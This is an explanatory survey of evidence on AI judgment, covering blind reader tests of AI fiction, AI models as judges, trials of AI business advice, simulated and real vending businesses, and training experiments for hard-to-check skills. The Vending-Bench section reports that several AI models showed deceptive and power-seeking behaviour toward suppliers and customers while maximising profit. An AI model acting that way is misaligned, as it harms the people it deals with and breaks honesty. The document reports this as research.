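Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave both kinds of judge the same passages. They paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers received a detailed account of what happens in a real passage and wrote their own version, guided by 20 samples of the author's work and a description of the style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of excerpts.

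Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised body of text. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the passages, leaving out those used in the contest. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human imitations of the same author.

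The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They chose which of two excerpts was better written or, when also shown the author's real passage, which was closer to the author's style.

| Judges and question | AI chosen, ordinary prompting | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
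| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than these percentages. If judges choose the AI 74% of the time, the odds for the AI are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the odds for the human are about 0.35. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of roughly 8. Similarly, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing before fine-tuning means that trained writers chose the human excerpt a little over 70% of the time.

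With ordinary prompting, the trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers mildly preferred the AI's. Both groups read the same texts, so the reversal must come from the judges. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the judges' written reasons, using an earlier panel of 131 general readers. Those readers mostly cared about clarity, organisation and flow, and often praised an excerpt for being easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

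General readers also agreed with one another much less than trained writers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained writers scored 0.41 on quality and general readers 0.08. Two general readers therefore picked the same excerpt only about 55% of the time, so their 57% preference for AI was a slight majority among people with very different tastes. For humour, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a similar contrast, with agreement of 0.12 among ordinary people rating how funny texts were and 0.40 among joke writers, though the two groups rated different texts.

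Agreement among trained writers is some evidence that they were responding to real features of the writing, but it could also reflect shared taste. All 28 lived in the United States, and their programmes teach similar ideas about good prose. The researchers who ranked AI safety proposals may likewise have shared favourite methods.

The most surprising result is that trained writers came to prefer the AI's writing on quality after fine-tuning, but this result is also the least secure. The 95% interval for their 58% preference for AI runs from about 52% to 63%, and the fine-tuned AI contributed only 30 excerpts. The fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count combines both groups of judges, and 21 general readers but only three trained writers judged each pair. Chakrabarty and Dhillon give more lopsided figures for the trained writers, who preferred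 human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% after it. Those figures match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they probably count each pair by the majority vote of its three trained writers.

### Missing ability or default style

A little training on one author's books was enough for GPT-4o to beat skilled young writers at this task, which suggests it could already write good literary prose. The median cost of the training and writing was $81 per author. The model's success also had almost nothing to do with how much text the author had published, which would be odd if it were learning to write from those books. More plausibly, it had already absorbed many styles during pretraining, and fine-tuning moved it away from its default style.

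An AI detector called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were much less likely to choose an excerpt that Pangram scored as strongly AI-like, while the score made little difference to general readers. After fine-tuning, the trained writers' aversion largely disappeared. Cliché frequency accounted for about 16% of the original aversion. All three stylistic features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured together accounted for about a quarter, so most of what put the trained writers off remains unidentified.

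The comparison before and after fine-tuning is imperfect because the prompted excerpts came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone imitating 30. The human writers had 20 samples to work from, whereas each fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice, which may not be what they do best. Nobody asked the judges whether the AI's excerpt was better than the author's own, so the study shows that AI can imitate Han Kang better than a talented student can, but not that it can write as well as she does.

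Even so, the result suggests that testing AI with ordinary prompting can overstate its lag in judgment. In 2024, expert judges in such a test would have found AI far behind, but much of that gap came from how the model wrote without further training.

AI may still lack other abilities. The instructions gave every writer the events of the passage, so the AI didn't have to invent a character or decide how a story should end. *StoryScope* (2026) studies such decisions, using 304 narrative features to compare stories that a human and five AI models wrote for each of 10,272 prompts. Even after edits removed differences of style, a program could separate AI stories from human ones with a score of 93.9 out of 100. The five models made similar choices, so their habits evidently aren't limited to clichés. These habits may be another default that training could change, and AI stories aren't worse just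 because they differ from human ones.

A 450-word excerpt is also too short to show whether a reader would get bored. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports an experiment in which avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They struggled to identify the AI translations but still preferred the human ones, which they praised for immersion and naturalness. The quality of the AI translations also varied more within a book. Both versions had the same plot and characters, so the preference was about the prose. AI that can match a good writer for one page may therefore still write worse over thirty pages.

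### Sameness across models

A reader who compares one AI story with one human story can't tell whether the AI would have written nearly the same story for the next reader. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for this kind of repetition by asking models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted the answers into numbers that represent meaning and used these to score similarity, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly said that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers called it a weaver.

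Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question are bound to resemble one another. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected human answers to the same questions, and those might also resemble one another, since people also compare time to a river.

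In their re-analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers still included a river. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the figure was 85.1%. Only 13.6% of all answers included a weaver, so they dispute that the answers form two clusters, but agree that most use the same metaphor. Of the twelve topics they tried, time also produced some of the least varied answers. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, which suggests that sameness, like the clichés, is at least partly a default.

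A study that included human stories for comparison offers better evidence of a difference between people and AI. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports the study's finding that AI models asked repeatedly for stories reused plot elements, while plots by human writers rarely recurred. This repetition might not matter to a publisher choosing one manuscript, but it would matter to a magazine that receives hundreds of submissions and might matter to a reader on their fifth AI novel, even though each of those texts could win a blind comparison.

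### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI model instead. Developers can also use its scores to train writing models. In *Art or Artifice?*, the three AI judges' answers to the 14 tests had almost no correlation with the experts' answers.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 2,480 pairs of human stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The models had to pick the story with more votes. Fein and colleagues chose pairs in which the winner was the more recent story, so that it had not simply had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the winner was the longer story as often as the shorter one, and length would not give away the answer.

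Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ready-made models, was right 73% of the time. Much smaller models that Fein and colleagues had trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Having a trained model write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. Written reasoning usually helps in mathematics and code, but the features people enjoy in a story may be hard to put into an argument. However, Fein and colleagues trained the model on reasoning from GPT-4.1, so the drop may reflect weak explanations more than any general limit on reasoning about fiction.

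Fein and colleagues then had OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used a trained judge to pick the best and worst. Human readers preferred the judge's highest-rated story 57% of the time and its lowest-rated story 41%. That is a modest gap between the top and bottom of 64 stories, although general readers agree so little that no judge could predict their preferences very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Reddit votes also measure popularity on one forum, where twists and jokes do well, so a model that predicted them perfectly might still disagree with the trained writers in the fine-tuning study.

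AI judges may also favour AI writing. In a blind test in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity. The stories scored about equally overall, and the only two significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the AI. Model judges, however, strongly preferred the AI stories.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that models' scores matched the human averages less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. This is partly a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when a researcher keeps only items with similar scores. It still matters in practice, because a writer revising a good draft is usually choosing between versions of similar quality.

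### Quizzes and prizes

The biggest blind test of 2026 was a *New York Times* quiz in March. More than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. With that many readers, sampling error is negligible, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and a different five could easily have reversed so small a lead. The AI also had a considerable advantage, because the newspaper asked it to pick the human passages and then write its own versions. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) says that not all the choices were especially good and that one was recognisable to any reader of modern American poetry.

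Literary prizes test longer works under more realistic conditions, but they rarely reveal how much the AI contributed. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists dozens of cases. At Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which allows AI, organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 (23%) as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI use made no difference, the chance of three or more such winners would be about 4%. But the author of the top story apparently had AI invent only the name of a fictional disease, and another winner extensively rewrote ChatGPT's material, correcting its logic and changing the ending.

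A Chinese contest in 2023 came closer to a blind test. Shen Yang used 66 rounds of prompting to have AI generate an entire science fiction story, including the title and the author's pen name. The organiser hid the AI's role from the judges, who gave the story a second prize. But 18 stories shared that prize, and 90 of roughly 200 entries won something, so the judges did not single it out as exceptional.

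Disputed cases show how hard AI writing has become to identify. Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won Simbarashe Kundizeza the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. As Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, the organisers let the award stand after interviewing him and examining metadata from his drafts. After a similar dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, the prize's foundation was satisfied that its winner, Jamir Nazir, had not used AI, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). If the Caine Prize reached the right conclusion, Pangram wrongly flagged a prize-winning story, even though it had not misclassified a single human excerpt in the fine-tuning study. Its low score for fine-tuned text shows that it can also miss AI writing.

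### Standards that take decades

These studies can show whether particular readers could tell if AI wrote a text, and which text they preferred. They can't show whether AI has written anything of lasting value, because the earliest experiments are only a few years old and literary reputations can take much longer to form. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly and became a classic only decades after Herman Melville's death.

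Expert opinion is the natural proxy for literary quality, and some psychologists define creativity by it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Amabile and Pillemer's view that a product is creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. By that definition, a blind panel of experts could determine how creative a work is in a week. The same paper cites a 2004 study that found extremely high agreement among experts about teenagers' essays, poems and stories. But teenagers' work probably varies a great deal in quality, which makes it easier to rank than stories by accomplished writers.

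Experts can also disagree with other experts when they don't know whose work they are reading. In 1975 the writer Ross retyped *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award, and submitted it to publishers under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin rejected it, although several people there had read it "with admiration for writing and style". The editors may have overlooked a masterpiece, the prize jury may have overrated the book, or the editors may have admired it but doubted it would sell. We can't tell which, but in any of these cases, professional readers who admired a book in a blind reading still turned down one that a jury had given a prize.

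Another limit of imitation contests is that they reward closeness to a style readers already admire. Judges who prefer that style may mark down a writer who is inventing a new one. A fine-tuned model could win every such contest without showing that it can invent a style worth imitating, as Virginia Woolf did.

AI may also change the standards for judging writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them that AI had written excerpts they had preferred. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some began to value writing for the writer's process and intentions instead of the quality of the text. If critics do the same, AI fiction could lose standing even as its prose improves, and blind tests would not measure that change.

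## Strategic advice tested in firms, simulations and expert comparisons

A company's profit or loss is an objective result, but it is poor evidence of whether the company's strategy was good, because a company makes each big decision once, luck plays a large part, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose good advice raises a shop's chance of surviving its first year from 50% to 60%. If we compare one shop that got this advice with one that didn't, half the time both survive or both fail, and we learn nothing. In the other half, only the shop without advice survives two times in five.

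Researchers can estimate the average effect of strategic advice by giving it to a random half of a large group of companies and comparing the two halves' average earnings. They still can't tell what any one company would have earned otherwise. Having investors rate plans or letting AI run a simulated company is cheaper, but these methods don't all measure the same thing. A company's results depend on the quality of the advice, the owner's skill in choosing among suggestions, and how well somebody carries out the plan.

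### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. In 2023 the researchers gave about half of them a WhatsApp assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered any business question. The others received a written business guide, and only one participant mentioned it afterwards. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profits into one index.

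On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the trial rules out a large average gain but not a modest one.

The average combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare. Performance rose by about 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median and fell by about 8% among the rest (nearly 10% in the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The evidence for the loss is stronger, because its interval lies entirely below zero (−0.15 to −0.03 standard deviations), while the interval for the gain just includes zero (−0.02 to 0.38).

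Otis and colleagues then looked for the cause in 4,810 messages to the assistant and in the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. A program trained to guess an owner's group from the questions was right 49% of the time, and one trained on the answers was right 48%, no better than chance. But the two groups acted on different suggestions. The weaker owners were 12 percentage points more likely than weaker owners without AI to report advertising or cutting prices. Those steps reduce profits unless they bring in enough new customers. The stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a detergent that customers wanted.

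The researchers conclude that the stronger owners had better judgment about which advice to follow. This is plausible, but the trial didn't randomise judgment, so other differences between the owners could explain the result. Owners of more profitable businesses may also have had more money to spend on a new product, or customers who could afford it. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, and a program that can't distinguish two sets of answers might still miss small differences in their quality.

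The design also left the hardest part of strategy, choosing what to do, to the owner. The researchers had instructed the assistant to answer each question with three to five suggestions, and the average owner received about 24 during the trial. A good human adviser might have said which one to try first and which would ruin a shop with thin margins. The trial therefore measures the advice, the owner's choice and the execution together, and its main finding concerns the owner's choice. It can't show whether GPT-4 would have chosen well if asked for a single recommendation. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests giving the AI a business's accounts and information about its competitors so that it can leave out generic advice that doesn't fit.

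### Consultants with a persuasive wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which selects people for their skill at business problems. The consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it. The model dates from spring 2023, so the results are as old as the Kenyan ones.

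About half the consultants did 18 tasks to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Graders who didn't know who had used AI gave the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with AI, and 5.9 with AI and the course. The consultants with AI also finished more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Those who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained the most, the opposite of the pattern in Kenya. One likely reason is that almost any competent answer was usable here, so the consultants had less need to tell good suggestions from harmful ones.

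The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet looked complete without them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had built the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

| Consultants' conditions | Correct recommendation | Rating for clarity and persuasiveness, out of 10 | Average time |
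|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a short course | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The drop in correct answers doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants, because it comes from a single case chosen to mislead the AI. The ratings have wider implications. The graders, other BCG consultants and business students, did not know the right answer and assessed only how well each recommendation was argued. They rated wrong answers written with AI higher than wrong answers written without it. Wrong answers written with AI scored an estimated average of around 7 out of 10, while right answers written without it averaged 6. A chief executive who had only the memos could easily have followed the worse advice.

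This experiment measures how well people use AI on a problem with a known answer, not whether a company that took the advice would have prospered. It also gives a reason to distrust studies that score strategic advice by how convincing experts find it. Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* describes a benchmark that reduces this problem by requiring exact numbers. Experienced consultants write a marking scheme for each task, and an AI agent has to combine client data, market segments and financial figures. A fluent essay with the wrong total would lose marks. But requiring exact answers makes the test favour the parts of consulting that can be checked, and a model could value a merger correctly without recognising that the client should sell a division instead.

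### Newer trials of the user's skill

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field trial on where companies use AI, involving 515 fast-growing startups. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, explains that every startup received access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

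The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The largest gains in revenue were at the 90th percentile and above, or about 25 companies in each group, so a few very successful startups account for much of the difference. The programme also lasted only ten weeks, and early revenue may not predict which companies survive.

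Both groups had the same AI, so the trial tests the founders' skill in finding uses for it and provides little evidence about the quality of AI advice. But founders in the comparison group could have asked the models where in their business to use AI, and they still found fewer uses than founders who had read about other companies. Either they didn't ask and missed an opportunity, or they asked and got answers less useful than the case studies, in which case the models gave poor strategic advice on a subject they should handle well.

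AI might also improve strategy by training the people who make it. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who had practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their final business plans, against 60.5% for students who had not. But the comparison includes only 52 students, 16 of them without the tool, and the p-value of 0.047 is barely below the usual threshold. Business plan scores are also only a proxy for how well a business would perform.

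Other recent experiments give less reason to expect that AI will automatically help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites research by Kanis and colleagues in which AI changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. It also cites Camuffo and colleagues, who found that the design of the AI tool affected whether people questioned its suggestions or accepted them.

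### Business plans judged by investors

If investors can recognise a good plan, researchers can evaluate it without waiting for the company to succeed or fail. For *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) took ten plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European accelerator, a programme that funds and mentors startups. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. They also corrected the language in the human plans so that good grammar wouldn't give the AI an advantage.

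The judges were 250 people with investment experience, who saw either the human or the AI version of each plan without knowing which it was. They rated the AI versions slightly higher, by 0.14 standard deviations. The difference came entirely from the five plans that the accelerator had rejected, where the AI versions led by 0.29 standard deviations, and there was no lead on the five it had accepted. GPT-3.5 could therefore improve on a weak entrepreneur's plan but not on a good one's, although ten plans is a small sample. The AI also started from a problem that a person had already identified, and identifying the problem may be the most important part of a startup's strategy.

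In a second study, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the investors who had judged the plans. Agreement between two individual investors was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, one investor's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.38 with the average of four others, so GPT-3.5 was closer to the panel's opinion than a typical member would be. It agreed with the investors most about the financial plans (0.57) and least about innovation (0.21).

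Like the researchers who rated AI safety proposals, the investors may share mistaken ideas, and GPT-3.5 may have learned the same ones. The BCG experiment shows that AI can present a bad recommendation well, and the same weakness can go unnoticed in a plan that is never tested with customers.

### Business plans judged by results

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde tested judgment against a real outcome, the money raised by 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so no model could have learned the results. The models compared every pair of projects, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. A group of 346 managers made the same kind of comparisons from the same information, and three investors with business degrees ranked all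 the projects under supervision.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for Gemini and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the humans. Several other models exceeded 0.60. Neither averaging forecasts nor combining people with AI beat the best model alone.

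With only 30 projects, Gemini's correlation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and picking the best of many models after seeing the results slightly exaggerates its lead. But several models did well, and Csaszar and colleagues report that the differences from the human scores are statistically significant. The human comparison is a more serious weakness. The managers came from an online survey site and had little reason to study each project as they would with their own money at stake, and three investors are too few to represent the profession.

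The tournament measures foresight, which is one part of strategy, and AI forecasters' success on other questions makes this result less surprising. Nobody had to devise a plan, and no competitor could respond to one. The amount a product raised on Kickstarter also reflects how much the public liked its description, which a language model trained on a vast amount of marketing may be unusually good at predicting. The amount raised doesn't show whether the company later delivered the product at a profit. Ranking 30 finished pitches also doesn't test whether a model can predict what would happen if a founder halved the price.

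Csaszar and colleagues expect that once AI foresight is widespread, the advantage will move to companies with private data, unusual ways of framing a problem, and the ability to act quickly on a prediction. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim warned in their 2024 paper that AI of that period would tend to propose strategies similar to those already in its training data. That would be a particular handicap in business, where a sound plan may fail because too many rivals have adopted it.

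### Simulated shops and real ones

In a simulation, researchers can give every model the same company and run the same year repeatedly. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 puts an AI agent in charge of a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent spends a year buying stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and dealing with late deliveries and refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

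*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary from spring 2026, lists $7,204 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, nearly nine times as much as Sonnet 4.6. But this is a calculation of what a good strategy could earn, and most people would probably make much less. IntuitionLabs reports that in the first version of the benchmark, the human baseline was $844 and leading models made thousands of dollars. AI looks far better than people on the first version and far worse on the second, largely because the human standards are so different.

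The benchmark mainly tests execution. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model that loses track of its orders will do badly even with a good plan. The shortfall from $63,000 could therefore come from poor strategy, careless execution or both. A developer could train a model repeatedly on the simulated year, rewarding the most profitable decisions, but good scores would then show only that AI can learn strategy where somebody has written the rules.

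Scoring by profit can also reward behaviour that a sensible owner would forbid. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all showed deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in the simulation. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models. The instructions stress maximising profit, so some of this behaviour is a response to the task. Even so, deceiving suppliers or customers is good strategy only if the simulator leaves out the lawsuits and lost trust that would follow in reality.

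Trials in real shops include those consequences, but so far they have produced more anecdotes than measurements. In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold some goods below cost, gave others away and quickly lost money. These were failures of basic management that a competent shopkeeper would have avoided, but they are weak evidence of whether the model could have planned a company's next five years. The model is also several generations old.

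According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users by that month. Six language models had run them and sold over $14,000 of goods. The company stresses that these were sales, not profits. Without a comparison to human managers running similar machines in similar places, even profits would not show whether the AI had made good decisions, since a badly run machine may stay in business in a busy office.

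### Too few repeated tests to show a trend

There is too little evidence to say how quickly AI's strategic advice is improving, or whether it is falling further behind AI's mathematics. GPT-4 harmed weaker Kenyan businesses in 2023 and Gemini beat managers in 2026, but that difference may come from the tests rather than from progress in the models. The Kenyan trial measured profits after owners had chosen among suggestions, while the Kickstarter tournament measured predictions that nobody had to act on. Of these tests, only Vending-Bench 2 gives successive models the same business to run, and its scores combine strategy with execution.

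Field trials are too slow and imprecise to fill the gap soon. If one AI adviser raised business performance by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, a trial as precise for its size as the Kenyan one would need about 3,200 businesses for that difference to equal two standard errors. Both advisers would probably be obsolete before the results appeared. The BCG experiment, for example, used a model from spring 2023 and was published in a journal in March 2026. Repeating the Kickstarter tournament every few months would be much cheaper, because fundraising campaigns end within weeks. It would show whether newer models are better at spotting promising ventures, but testing whether they give better advice would still require companies to follow it.

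## Training experiments on skills that are hard to check

Comparing finished models reveals little about what gave them good judgment, because developers change the data, the model's size and the training method together. A training experiment changes one of these and holds the rest fixed. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether practice on checkable problems makes a model better at other tasks, and whether they can train judgment directly, using delayed verdicts or proxies as the reward.

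### Transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Its score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% on the 2024 AIME contest, from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions. The other copy was trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. It did nearly as well on the contest, at 52.0%, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to about 42%, while the first copy's stayed near 70%.

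Reinforcement learning on mathematics can therefore help with other subjects. But all the tests had answer keys, so the experiment shows transfer from one checkable task to another and provides little evidence about judgment.

The result also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier project. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. One possible reason for the difference between the models is that Qwen, unlike Gemma, had not been through instruction training, so it had more easy improvements left to make.

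Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after the mathematics training, with 16 answers to each question, and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Performance on a new task improves if the favoured strategies work there and worsens if the task needs a strategy that training has made rare. If this is right, mathematics practice could improve the parts of strategic advice that resemble calculation and harm the parts that require weighing several incomplete considerations, but nobody has tested this.

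Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the source of the prompts and whether an answer checker or a reward model supplied the reward. They then tested the copies on mathematics and open-ended conversation. For conversation, an AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of another model, and the table shows how often the judge preferred the copy's answers.

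| Prompts and source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many school and university subjects, answer checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many school and university subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
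| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics produced 45% of the improvement that chat training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. That is substantial transfer, though some of it may only reflect a raw pretrained model learning to answer in an orderly way. More checkable training did not close the gap with chat training. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

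In the other direction, the copy trained on chat requests did about as well at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. When Yin and colleagues then trained the chat-trained copy on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Training on problems with checkable answers can therefore undo some of what a model has learned from a judge.

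Pleasing a judge in one exchange takes far less judgment than writing a good novel or choosing a company's strategy. The models are also small, and transfer may be stronger in large ones. Still, the results count against the simplest version of each prediction. Mathematics training improves open-ended answers, but adding more of it is a poor substitute for feedback on those answers.

Rewarding right answers can also damage a model's calibration, the part of judgment that matches confidence to accuracy. A confident mistake and a cautious wrong guess both earn zero, so training doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. Rewarding accurate probabilities instead of right answers addresses this problem.

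### Rewards from resolved forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before betting closed and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, so smaller errors brought higher rewards.

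The standard algorithm, which DeepSeek also used, made the model overconfident because it divides each answer's distance from the average reward by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 99%. The bolder forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.17 lower if it doesn't. Over ten such events, one loss of 0.17 outweighs nine gains of 0.01, so the accurate forecast scores higher overall. But dividing by the standard deviation turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1, so training favours the bolder forecast because it wins nine times out of ten.

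With this algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share fell to 8%, but the model sometimes switched into Chinese or wrote gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both.

Turtel and colleagues' best system trained on another 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each question it answered. On 1,265 later questions it scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. It closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market, partly by combining forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later improved a larger model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error.

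Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal because a model with bad reasoning can still be right half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Language models wrote these questions from 248,000 news articles and then filtered them, leaving about 52,000. More than 40% of the questions chosen in an earlier step contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

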